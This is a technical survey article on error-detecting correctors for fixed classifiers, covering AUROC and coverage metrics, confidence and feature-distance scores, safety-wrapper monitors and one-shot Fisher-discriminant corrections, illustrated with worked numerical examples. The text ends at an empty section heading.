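# Error-detecting correctors for black-box classifiers and their theoretical limits

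## A fixed classifier and a second model that checks it

A corrector is a second model, usually small, that checks a trained classifier's answers and flags those it predicts are wrong. It leaves the classifier unchanged. Engineers use a corrector when they depend on a model that makes mistakes and that they cannot or would rather not retrain.

In a typical case, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016, *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*) trained the VGG-11 neural network to detect pedestrians, using 114,000 pictures with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. It classified all of these pictures correctly. On 435 frames of Nottingham street video, it reported a pedestrian correctly 2,896 times and wrongly 189 times. Because such a detector is fixed, one that sees the same shopfront every day can raise the same false alarm every day. Its owner may have neither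 the original training pictures nor the computing power to retrain it.

The researchers added filters, which they called "trash models", to cancel the network's false reports of pedestrians. Each filter was a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold. For each reported pedestrian, the inputs were the 4,096 activations of the network's second-to-last fully connected layer, and the filter cancelled the report if the sum passed the threshold. A filter built for one false alarm removed it without cancelling reports of real pedestrians, but filters that had to cover more false alarms also cancelled more correct reports.

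The network here is the base classifier, the fixed model whose answers need checking. The filter is the corrector, which accepts or flags each answer. The 4,096 numbers are the feature vector, which the corrector receives for each case.

After a flag, the system can abstain, withholding the answer and leaving the case to a person or a fallback. The consequences of abstaining depend on the application. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a car can brake when its obstacle detector withholds an answer, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Alternatively, the system can pass the case to another decision rule, which supplies a new answer. For the pedestrian detector that rule is trivial, since rejecting "pedestrian" leaves only "no pedestrian". With a thousand possible labels, a flag doesn't identify which of the other 999 is right. *Correction of AI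 systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the flagging part of a corrector as universal and the replacement rule as specific to the task.

Some systems can both correct a prediction and abstain. *PRISM* (Swarup and Hiremath, 2026) forecasts the winner of a cricket match during its second innings. One model makes the forecast and another estimates the risk that it is wrong. If the risk is too high, the system looks up the 50 most similar match situations from past seasons. It issues a replacement forecast if those cases support one strongly enough, and otherwise gives no forecast.

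### Counting good and bad flags

Suppose a base classifier gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a corrector sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Flagged | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The error rate, *e*, is the share of all answers that are wrong: 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong answers that the corrector flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of right answers that it flags, 90 in 900, or 10%. Coverage is the share of all answers that it accepts, 83%. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, 20 in 830, or about 2.4%. In symbols:

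coverage = 1 − *eh* − (1 − *e*)*a*

accepted error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) / coverage

More than half of the flags in the table fall on right answers, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. That share grows as the base classifier becomes more accurate. If its error rate were 1% and the corrector's rates stayed the same, the corrector would flag 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones out of every 1,000 answers.

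Papers use different denominators for their rates. Khokhar and colleagues report a "residual" misclassification probability, which divides the 20 remaining errors by all 1,000 answers and so gives 2%, not 2.4%. In PRISM, coverage includes the replaced forecasts as well as the accepted ones. Swarup and Hiremath report 82.4% accuracy at 88.5% coverage, against 70.2% for the best ordinary classifier they tried. They warn against subtracting one accuracy from the other, because the 70.2% covers every case and the 82.4% covers only those that received a forecast. In their separate runs on the two test seasons, coverage was only about 57% and 52%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 88.5%.

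All of these rates describe a batch of answers, whereas the error probability at an input is the chance that the base classifier's answer to that exact input is wrong. Nobody observes this probability directly, so most correctors compute a score that is supposed to rise and fall with it, and flag a case when the score passes a threshold.

Moving the threshold trades hits against false alarms, so researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing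 gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%, which many papers write as 0.5 and 1. AUROC does not depend on the classifier's error rate, so it is useful for comparing correctors but a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will face.

A second common measure is the false-alarm rate at a 95% hit rate. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) reports both measures for a detector that reads only a classifier's output probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the base classifier was 95% accurate, and the detector had an AUROC of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 17.9% at a 95% hit rate. Even with that AUROC, catching about 47 of the 50 wrong answers in 1,000 still means flagging about 170 right ones.

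Some other papers report a similar-looking figure but treat right answers, not wrong ones, as the positives. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which here means the share of wrong answers accepted when 95% of right answers are accepted. This figure is not comparable with the DOCTOR figure, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

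### How much of the model the corrector can see

With the least access, a corrector can read only the classifier's output: the label or, for a language model, the text of its answer. Some classifiers also provide output probabilities, the numbers they assign to each possible label. With full access, the corrector can read hidden-layer activity, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes before its answer, as the pedestrian filter did. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), draws much the same distinctions. Methods that use only the final answers fit almost any model but ignore useful information, while methods that use a model's inner properties probably work better but must be tailored to that model. Most of the work surveyed uses output probabilities.

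The term "black box" covers different levels of access in different papers. Granese and colleagues call their setting "totally black box" although the detector sees every output probability. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) counts the probabilities that a language model gives its words as white-box information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adopt a scheme that classes access to these probabilities as "gray-box", between black-box and white-box.

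Much of the corrector literature is black-box only in the sense that it leaves the model unchanged, since the corrector still reads the model's internal signals. In Gorban and colleagues' 2018 paper, the corrector can use any input, internal or output signal of the system. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) gives hidden-layer outputs as its example of what a corrector might read. Customers who rent a model over the internet generally cannot get these outputs, though a company that runs its own network can. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI had withdrawn word-level probabilities from its reasoning models, Google had disabled them on Gemini 3.x, Anthropic had never offered them, and no leading provider exposed hidden states. It also reports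 that none of 13 detection methods that needed such signals could be run on the three companies' current models.

A corrector without access to hidden states may lose less than one would expect. Li and colleagues first built the strongest detector they could from prompts, answers, output probabilities and repeated samples. Adding hidden states then raised AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain could not have been much larger, because the generated identifier alone was almost enough to detect errors on that task. The detector also used output probabilities, which many commercial services now withhold.

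In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a checker on the questions and answers of seven language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It reached an AUROC of 0.863 on answers it had not seen, but only 0.813 without labels identifying the model that answered and the benchmark the question came from. Users' questions don't come with benchmark labels, so the lower figure is probably the fairer guide to everyday use.

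### Checking, retraining and calibrating

Retraining changes the base classifier itself and takes computing power and data. Gorban and colleagues warn in the 2018 paper that it can introduce new mistakes and damage existing skills. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) notes that nobody can guarantee that the retrained system will beat the old one. It therefore lists four desired properties of a corrector: it should be simple, leave the old system's skills intact, learn in one step rather than by repeated adjustment, and allow new fixes that do not undo earlier ones. Leaving the skills intact amounts to keeping the false-alarm rate close to zero. The list does not include catching unseen errors, although the 2016 version did ask that the corrector's parts be able to generalize.

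Hendrickx and colleagues note that a base classifier that is trained first and then kept fixed cannot specialize in the cases the checker will leave to it. Training the two together allows this specialization.

Calibration and error detection both concern confidence, but they are different properties. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for detecting errors. Its right and wrong answers all have the same score, so its AUROC is 50%.

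In practice, better calibration doesn't necessarily make confidence scores much better at picking out errors. Hayes and colleagues asked language models to state their confidence and then recalibrated the scores. Platt scaling, a standard method, cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 but left AUROC at 0.610 because it doesn't change the order of the scores. A more flexible method cut the ECE to 0.009 but raised AUROC only to 0.644. Pinocchio's scores were much worse calibrated than either recalibrated set, with an ECE of 0.107, but far better at picking out errors.

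Calibration methods applied during training can even make errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues tested several on image classifiers. Label smoothing, which discourages a network from putting nearly all its probability on one label, lowered the AUROC of a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10 from about 91% to 82%. They argue that this happens because such methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy but push the scores of right and wrong answers closer together. A low calibration error is therefore no evidence that a corrector works, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) lists confusing the evaluation of calibration with that of error detection among the field's shortcomings.

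### Two lines of work

The older line of work began with the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, a classifier withholds its answer when the most probable label is not probable enough. Papers by Flores in 1958 and by Chow and Hellman in 1970 developed the idea. In October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced a simple version for neural networks that uses the probability of the chosen label as the score. This score reached an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10.

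The first paper by Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors on "legacy" AI systems, meaning systems already in use, dates from the same month. Researchers working on the reject option try to identify which answers in a whole stream are too doubtful to give. Gorban's group instead started with a single known error and asked whether a very simple device could remove it without affecting anything else. They gave a geometric argument that this gets easier as feature vectors get longer.

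A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers the list holds. It can represent a point in space, with two numbers for a point on a sheet of paper and three for a point in a room. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 1) and (2, −1) have an inner product of 6 − 1 = 5. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, and two vectors at right angles have an inner product of zero.

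A vector of weights, *w*, and a threshold, *t*, define a hyperplane, the set of points *x* whose inner product with *w* equals *t*. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the same kind of flat boundary in higher dimensions. It divides the space in two, and a linear corrector flags every point on one side. The neuron in the pedestrian filter did only this. A point is linearly separable from a set of other points if some hyperplane has the point on one side and the whole set on the other.

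The data can have fewer dimensions than the list has numbers. If all the points in a room lie on the floor, two numbers are enough to locate each one. The pedestrian vectors had 4,096 entries. But when Gorban and colleagues applied two standard tests for how many independent directions of variation to keep, one gave 13 and the other 45.

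## What the corrector reads and how it learns to spot errors

A corrector usually learns from the base classifier's past answers. Its builder runs the classifier on labelled cases that were not in the classifier's training data, marks each answer right or wrong, and records signals about each case, such as the output probabilities. A second model then learns to predict the mark from the signals. This is a two-class problem that a model as simple as logistic regression can handle. The builder then chooses a threshold on further labelled data and tests the result on cases not used in the earlier steps.

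*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used separate data for each of these steps. It trained a ResNet-18 network on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and used another 2,000 to choose which version of the network to keep. The remaining 3,000 were split equally into three sets, one for setting up a distance measure, one for fitting the error detectors and one for choosing thresholds. The 10,000 official test images were used only at the end, and the network misclassified 708 of them.

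One of the detectors combined three signals by logistic regression:

estimated error probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*v*₁ + *b*₂*v*₂ + *b*₃*v*₃

Each *v* is a signal, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one on the fitting images. The fitted constant *b*₀ was −3.146, so a case with average values for all three signals gets an error probability of about 4%. The weights were 0.767 for the top probability, 1.558 for entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and 0.588 for distance. Neither of the first two weights means much alone, because entropy normally falls as the top probability rises. The positive weight on the top probability applies only with the other signals held fixed, so it doesn't imply that confident answers are more often wrong.

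The labelled cases must not come from the classifier's training data. The pedestrian network made no mistakes on its training pictures, so they would have given a corrector no errors to learn from. Even a network that gets a few training cases wrong tends to be more confident on cases it has memorized than on new ones, so a corrector trained on the same data learns a link between confidence and error that won't hold when the classifier is in use.

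If labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, the builder can use out-of-fold predictions. The builder splits the data into, for example, five parts and trains five copies of the classifier, each on a different four parts. Each copy then classifies the cases in the part it was not trained on. The resulting errors are those of the copies, not of the classifier in use. The method also requires retraining, so someone who has bought a fixed model cannot use it.

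Swarup and Hiremath used held-out or out-of-fold predictions to train the error detector in PRISM, their cricket forecaster. The detector takes as input the predicted probability, its margin, uncertainty estimates, similarity to past match situations and disagreement between models. They chose its threshold on the 2024 season and tested it on 2025 and 2026. They also kept all observations from a match in the same partition, so that the detector could not train on one over and be tested on the next, which has the same final result.

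Their results may still be affected by a leak of test data. They write that PRISM's library of past situations holds only examples from the training seasons, but they report 8,665 indexed situations, which is the size of the whole dataset, including 2,568 test observations. If the library did include test matches, PRISM could have looked up the results it was supposed to predict.

Even with clean data, errors are scarce. The classifier got only 76 of Gogulapati's 1,000 fitting images wrong. If a classifier is 99.9% accurate, a builder would need about 100,000 labelled cases to collect 100 errors.

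### Scores computed from the output

A neural network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest error score is 1 minus the highest of these probabilities, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in 2016. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in case A, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in case B. A higher score means a greater suspected risk of error:

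| Score | Formula | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1 − max *p* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 1 − (highest *p* − second-highest *p*) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | −Σ *p* log *p* | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| DOCTOR | (1 − Σ *p*²) / Σ *p*² | 0.92 | 1.27 |

The top probability rates cases A and B as equally risky. The margin ranks A as riskier because A's two most likely labels have closer probabilities, while entropy and DOCTOR rank B as riskier because its probability is more spread out. In DOCTOR's formula, Σ *p*² is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities match, so the score is the odds that they differ. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) calls DOCTOR a richer measure than the top probability because it uses the whole distribution. With only two labels, all four scores rank cases in the same order.

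The energy score, −log Σ exp(*z*ₖ), uses the logits directly. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. The score therefore contains information that softmax discards, though this information may be unrelated to errors.

### Signals from inside the network and from altered inputs

ConfidNet (2019) trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* label. This probability would be an excellent error score because it is low even when the classifier is confidently wrong. If a wrong answer gets a probability of 99%, the true label gets at most 1%. The true label is unknown when the system is in use, so ConfidNet estimates its probability from the classifier's hidden activations.

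Other methods measure how unusual the hidden activity is. Gogulapati took the 512 activations just before ResNet-18's output and averaged them, for each label, over reference images that the network had classified correctly. The error score is the distance from a new image's activations, *u*, to the average for its predicted label, *c*, after rescaling each activation:

distance = √( (1/512) Σⱼ (*u*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)² )

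A corrector can treat an image that the network labels "cat" as suspect if its activations are far from those of a typical cat image. It can also apply a linear classifier, such as a Fisher discriminant, directly to the hidden-layer activations.

A corrector can also change the input slightly and check whether the classifier's answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of changes that leave the predicted label the same and to how stable the top probability is.

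### Whether anything beats the top probability

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared many of these methods in 2022 and found that the plain top probability was the best overall. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes it as the best score across a wide range of datasets and network designs. Two comparisons from late 2026 point the same way. The figures are AUROCs for detecting errors on ordinary, uncorrupted images:

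| Score | Gogulapati, one network | Kalita and Singh, mean of 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.9230 | 0.876 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 0.870 |
| Logit margin | | 0.874 |
| Energy | | 0.784 |
| Feature distance | 0.8224 | |
| Consistency under small changes | | 0.819 |
| Top probability and entropy, learned combination | 0.9235 | |
| Top probability, entropy and distance, learned combination | 0.8814 | |

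Adding distance as an input made Gogulapati's learned detector worse than the top probability alone, even though the top probability was also an input. Logistic regression weights are chosen to maximize the likelihood of the observed right-or-wrong labels, not to rank errors above right answers, and the detector was fitted on only 76 errors.

Gogulapati set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%. The entropy detector accepted 84.8% of test images, and the three-signal detector accepted 80.6%. Both caught about 75% of the errors, but the three-signal detector also flagged about 15% of correct answers, compared with 11% for entropy. The test covered one network on one dataset. Its distance measure was deliberately simple, so a better one might have helped.

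Kalita and Singh also explain why consistency adds so little. A change to the image can flip the label only if it moves the logits far enough for another label to overtake the winner. They prove that a flip requires

logit margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logits)

The output already contains the margin, so a flip can reveal something new only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin. But among images with similar margins, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. The score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Averaging the probabilities over altered copies worked better than measuring how much the copies disagreed. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the top probability.

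Some researchers do report beating the baseline. *RAT* (2025) reports that the robust radius, the size of the smallest input change that alters the label, outperforms the top probability on many benchmarks. *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* (2022) presents Risk Advisor, a learned detector that beat the base models' own confidence scores with few exceptions, for both neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees).

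The top probability still looks like the right starting point for a well-trained image network. A more elaborate corrector needs to beat it on the same classifier and test cases, and many papers don't run that comparison.

### Consulting other models

The top probability can be useless for other kinds of classifier. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. With common default settings, it keeps adding questions until each final group of training cases contains only one label, so it gives every answer a probability of 100%. Khokhar and colleagues (2025) used such a tree to detect network attacks and flagged any answer with a probability below 80%. The tree was wrong on 12.3% of test cases, and the rule flagged none of these errors.

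They then screened the inputs with a second model, an ensemble of randomized trees. The screen flagged 22.2% of cases and cut the wrong answers that got through to 2.6% of all cases. With a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, it again flagged 22.2% of cases, but errors fell only from 26.9% to 25.3%. The screen used only the input, not the classifier's answer, so it could not adapt to a particular classifier's mistakes.

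SPROUT, from the same group, does compare answers from different models. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, describe it as a safety wrapper, meaning software that surrounds a classifier and blocks suspect outputs. For tables of data, it computes 11 measures. Some use the classifier's probabilities, and some check whether the input looks normal. Others measure whether additional "checker" models, trained on the same task, agree with the classifier. A random forest of 30 trees then uses the 11 numbers to accept or flag the answer.

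The forest doesn't take the original data as input, so in principle it can work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Khokhar and colleagues trained it on the records of nine classifiers on 26 datasets, more than 13 million answers in all, and tested it on five other datasets. They repeated this with five different splits. A new user doesn't have to train the forest again but does need labelled data to train the checkers.

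On one dataset of network attacks, a logistic regression classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT flagged 22.64% of its answers, and none of the remaining answers were wrong. Results on images varied more. When AlexNet, an older image network, classified photographs of food, SPROUT reduced errors from 16.7% to 3.3% of all answers. On photographs of flowers and facial expressions, SPROUT removed only a few errors. It at least halved the errors of unsupervised classifiers, which learn without labels, but often left many.

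The corrector relied mainly on disagreement. In the version for labelled tables, measures that used checker models accounted for about 87% of the forest's total feature importance, a standard estimate of how much each input contributes to its decisions. The top probability and entropy together accounted for 6%. For images, the shares were 59% and 33%. Classification took four to five times as long with monitoring.

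Khokhar and colleagues compared SPROUT only with classifiers that had no monitor, so these results do not show that it beats a simple threshold. The near-perfect result also raises a more basic doubt, because the checkers included XGBoost, which is usually far more accurate on tabular data than logistic regression. If a checker is that much better than the base classifier, the owner could use the checker's answers instead.

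### Moving a detector to new data

A detector trained on one kind of data can lose most of its value on another. Kalita and Singh found that their consistency score was useful on images corrupted by random noise, where the networks were badly overconfident. Adding consistency signals to confidence signals raised AUROC by 0.13 when the combined detector was trained on labelled examples of the same noise. The gain was 0.009 when it was trained only on clean images, and 0.002 when it was trained on other kinds of corruption, such as blur. System owners seldom have labelled examples of a corruption before it appears.

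A threshold set on pictures from one generator can also fail on pictures from another. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* (2025) tests correctors for a ResNet50 network that separates real pictures from generated ones, with the threshold set on pictures from Stable Diffusion. On those pictures, the plain probability score caught 97% of errors and flagged 1.5% of correct answers. On pictures from another generator, VQDM, it caught 9% of errors and flagged 6% of correct answers, little better than flagging at random. A combination of several uncertainty measures caught 55% of the errors on VQDM but also flagged 38% of the correct answers.

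The same problem arises with language models, where a small model called a correctness probe uses the language model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right. The probe is trained in the usual way, but labeling answers as right or wrong is harder because a correct answer can take many forms. Such a probe may not be worth the effort, since Li and colleagues gained little from hidden states once their detector made good use of the outputs.

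Pinocchio, the checker built by Hayes and colleagues, did better when given labels naming the model and benchmark. From these labels, it can learn which models and benchmarks produce the most errors, which helps it rank a mixed pool of answers but not tell apart two answers from the same model on the same benchmark. A single AUROC computed over many datasets can therefore overstate how well a probe judges individual answers.

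### WisdomNet and the meaning of zero errors

Tran and Aygun (2021), in *WisdomNet*, report a classifier that made no errors on its test sets but rejected around 10% of cases or fewer in most of them. They start with a trained two-class network and add a third output, "reject", whose weights are all zero at first. They then relabel the training cases that the network got wrong as "reject" and continue training on those cases alone. This changes the whole network, so WisdomNet is not strictly a corrector of a fixed classifier.

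An absence of errors in a test does not mean that the true error rate is zero. Suppose the accepted error rate is really *p*. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* accepted cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero errors in *n* accepted cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Applied to WisdomNet's results, the rule gives:

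| Test | Cases | Error rate before | Accepted cases | Upper limit on accepted error rate (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 1.76% | about 51 | 5.9% |
| Banknotes | 137 | about 1% | about 135 | 2.2% |
| Radar signals | 81 | 3.71% | 70 | 4.3% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1,991 | about 0.6% | 1,907 | 0.16% |
| Cats and dogs | 400 | 2.5% | 374 | 0.8% |

In the three small tests, the upper limit is above the original network's error rate, so zero errors is weak evidence of improvement. On the breast cancer data, the original network made only one error. The result for handwritten digits is much stronger, because the original network made 11 errors and WisdomNet made none while rejecting 84 images.

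Even that limit holds only if Tran and Aygun fixed the network before looking at the test results, because anyone who trains until the test errors disappear can always report zero errors. All the examples in the extra training are labeled "reject", so the longer it runs, the more cases the network is likely to reject. Tran and Aygun acknowledge that it could end up rejecting everything, and they leave the best stopping time to future work. They do not report how they chose when to stop.

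WisdomNet also depends on having the right number of training errors. On the banknote data, it rejected up to 50% of cases when the original network's accuracy was below 91%. Tran and Aygun warn that with very few training errors, the network may not learn what its other mistakes look like. The method also worked less well with more labels. With five digits and a single "reject" output, WisdomNet rejected more than half the images. Giving each digit its own "reject" output lowered the rejection rate to 9.8% with no errors, but the rate was much higher with all ten digits.

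A strict enough threshold on the top probability can also remove every error from a test set, so the useful comparison is how many cases each method must reject to do so. Tran and Aygun write that thresholds would reject far too many, because networks sometimes give wrong answers with more than 95% confidence, but they give no figures comparing the two.

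## Removing known errors with one linear cut

Gogulapati's error detectors learned from 76 mistakes, which was barely enough. Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors wanted a corrector that could learn from a single mistake, given a record of cases the classifier got right.

Gorban and colleagues require a corrector to be simple, leave existing skills intact, allow later fixes and learn in one step. The last requirement excludes most standard training methods, which adjust a model's weights many times. In their first list of requirements, from 2016, they also asked for parts that the original system could reuse and that need little computation to run, and they wanted the corrector to leave the system's behaviour unchanged on far more cases than there are features. Without that last condition the task would be trivial, because with *n* features some hyperplane can split almost any *n* + 1 points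 into any two groups.

A single artificial neuron is simple, needs little computation and is already the standard part of a neural network. In high dimensions, one calculation with no trial and error can often produce a neuron that cancels a known mistake and nothing else, for reasons set out in the stochastic separation theorems of Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, points out that the owner can also undo the fix at any time, because the original system remains intact inside the corrected one.

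### The recipe

In 2018, Gorban and colleagues set out the method in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the cases, *m*, from every feature vector, so that the cloud of points sits around zero.
2. Find the principal components. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the cases vary along them. Drop the ones with very little variation.
3. Whiten the data, which means dividing each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that the cloud spreads equally in every direction.
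4. Write *y* for the known error and *z* for any other case, both in the new coordinates. Flag *z* if its inner product with *y* is at least α times the inner product of *y* with itself.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the threshold. At α = 1 the boundary runs exactly through the known error, and lower values move it towards the centre of the cloud. Without step 2, step 3 could divide by a tiny standard deviation in directions where the cases hardly vary, which would turn noise into large numbers.

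The same cut has a formula in the original coordinates. Let *C* be the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. If no components are dropped and α = 1, the rule is

*w* = *C*⁻¹(*y* − *m*); flag *x* if *w*·*x* ≥ *w*·*y*

This is a Fisher discriminant with only one point in the second group.

Suppose each case has two features, and the classifier was right on the cases at (14, 6), (14, 4), (6, 6) and (6, 4) but wrong on the one at (12, 7). The right cases have a mean of (10, 5) and standard deviations of 4 and 1. Their two features are uncorrelated, so whitening only requires dividing the first feature by 4 and the second by 1.

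| Case | Centred | Whitened | Score | Score without whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Right | (4, −1) | (1, −1) | −1.5 | 6 |
| Right | (−4, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | −6 |
| Right | (−4, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2.5 | −10 |
| Wrong | (2, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 4.25 | 8 |

Each case's score is its inner product with the error. After whitening, the error scores 4.25 and no correctly classified case scores above 2.5, so the cut isolates the error. Without whitening, the error scores 8 and a correctly classified case scores 10, so a cut that flags the error also flags that case. This happens because the first feature varies so widely that it dominates the score, while the second feature is the one that makes the error unusual.

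The threshold also determines which other cases the cut flags. A second error close to the first, at (12.4, 6.8), would score 3.9. A boundary through the first error would miss it, but setting α = 0.9 lowers the threshold to about 3.8, so the cut flags it. In this example, α could fall to about 0.6 before the cut flagged a correctly classified case.

### Computing cost

The usual alternative is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. Gorban and colleagues estimate that a common type of SVM takes between *M*² and *M*³ operations for *M* examples. A Fisher discriminant takes a number of operations proportional to *M*, plus those needed to invert the covariance matrix, which depend on the number of features. With ten times as many examples, the Fisher calculation takes about ten times as long, while the SVM could take a thousand times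 as long.

That is the worst case, however, and *Blessing of dimensionality* acknowledges that in practice the computation an SVM needs can grow in proportion to the number of examples, or even more slowly. The group itself trained linear SVMs on its pedestrian data. The Fisher method's firmer advantage is its explicit formula, which makes a search unnecessary.

### The pedestrian experiment

The base classifier was the VGG-11 pedestrian detector. To find pedestrians in video, the system moved a window across each frame at several scales and passed each crop to the network. The corrector then checked each crop that the network classified as a pedestrian.

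Gorban and colleagues first tried the method without whitening, which they called the spherical cap model. They picked false alarms at random from the network's test pictures and built a separate filter for each. Every filter removed its false alarm, but over 25 trials the filters kept an average of only 97.9% of the 114,000 true detections in the training pictures, so each filter wrongly removed about 2,400 of them on average.

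The Fisher cut did far better. The 4,096 activations in each feature vector were so strongly correlated that the covariance matrix was unusable as it stood, so the researchers kept the first 50 principal components. They again built a separate filter for each of 25 randomly chosen false alarms. Each filter removed its target and kept all 114,000 true detections, and the result was the same with 2,000 components. The researchers had calculated the covariance matrix from these same pictures, so this was not an independent test, but it does show how much whitening matters.

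To remove several errors with one neuron, they used the general form of the discriminant:

*w* = (*C*₁ + *C*₀)⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ and *C*₁ are the mean and covariance matrix of the errors, and *m*₀ and *C*₀ are those of the right answers. The threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring known error, so the cut flags all of them. With 25 errors and 50 components, the cut also cancelled some true detections. Perfect separation took more than 87 components. (The paper describes the 25 errors as coming from the training data, on which it also reports that the network made no errors, so they may have come from the test pictures.)

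Removing many errors with one cut is harder because the cut has to lie closer to the right answers. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their average is nearer to the centre than any one of them. *Blessing of dimensionality* shows that the cut's distance from the centre shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of errors, so a cut for 25 errors is about a fifth as far out as a cut for one. Extra dimensions compensate by leaving fewer right answers beyond the cut.

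### What the video results measure

The researchers then tested the cuts on video that the network had not seen in training. On the Nottingham footage, a Fisher cut lost more true detections the more errors it had to cover, while a linear SVM removed 13 false alarms without losing any true detections. The Fisher cut's advantage was that it removed considerably more false alarms than the researchers had used to build it.

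For two other videos, they report the totals before and after adding a filter:

| Video | Frames | True detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 288 | 490 → 489 | 31 → 0 |
| ETH Linthescher | 1,208 | 4,288 → 4,170 | 9 → 0 |

Both filters were SVMs, so these results don't directly test the one-step Fisher recipe. The INRIA filter was clearly worth using. The ETH filter removed 9 false detections but also cancelled 118 true ones, about 13 for each false detection removed. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.8%, but 99.8% of the network's detections were already correct, so even that low rate cancelled far more true detections than false ones. Each cancelled true detection is a real pedestrian that the detector no longer reports in that frame.

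The zeros in the last column probably show only that the filters removed the errors they were trained on. The team trained a new filter for each video and does not describe splitting that video's false alarms into training and test sets. The losses of true detections are more informative. In the Nottingham test of the SVM, at least, the examples of real pedestrians came from the network's original training pictures, so the pedestrians in the video were new to the filter.

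The extra false alarms that the Fisher cut caught in Nottingham are better evidence that a correction can generalize, but some may have been near-copies of the training errors, because neighbouring video frames often show the same object. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) treats removing a single error and generalizing that correction as different problems. The second requires separating two whole sets of points.

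### Cascades and pairs of neurons

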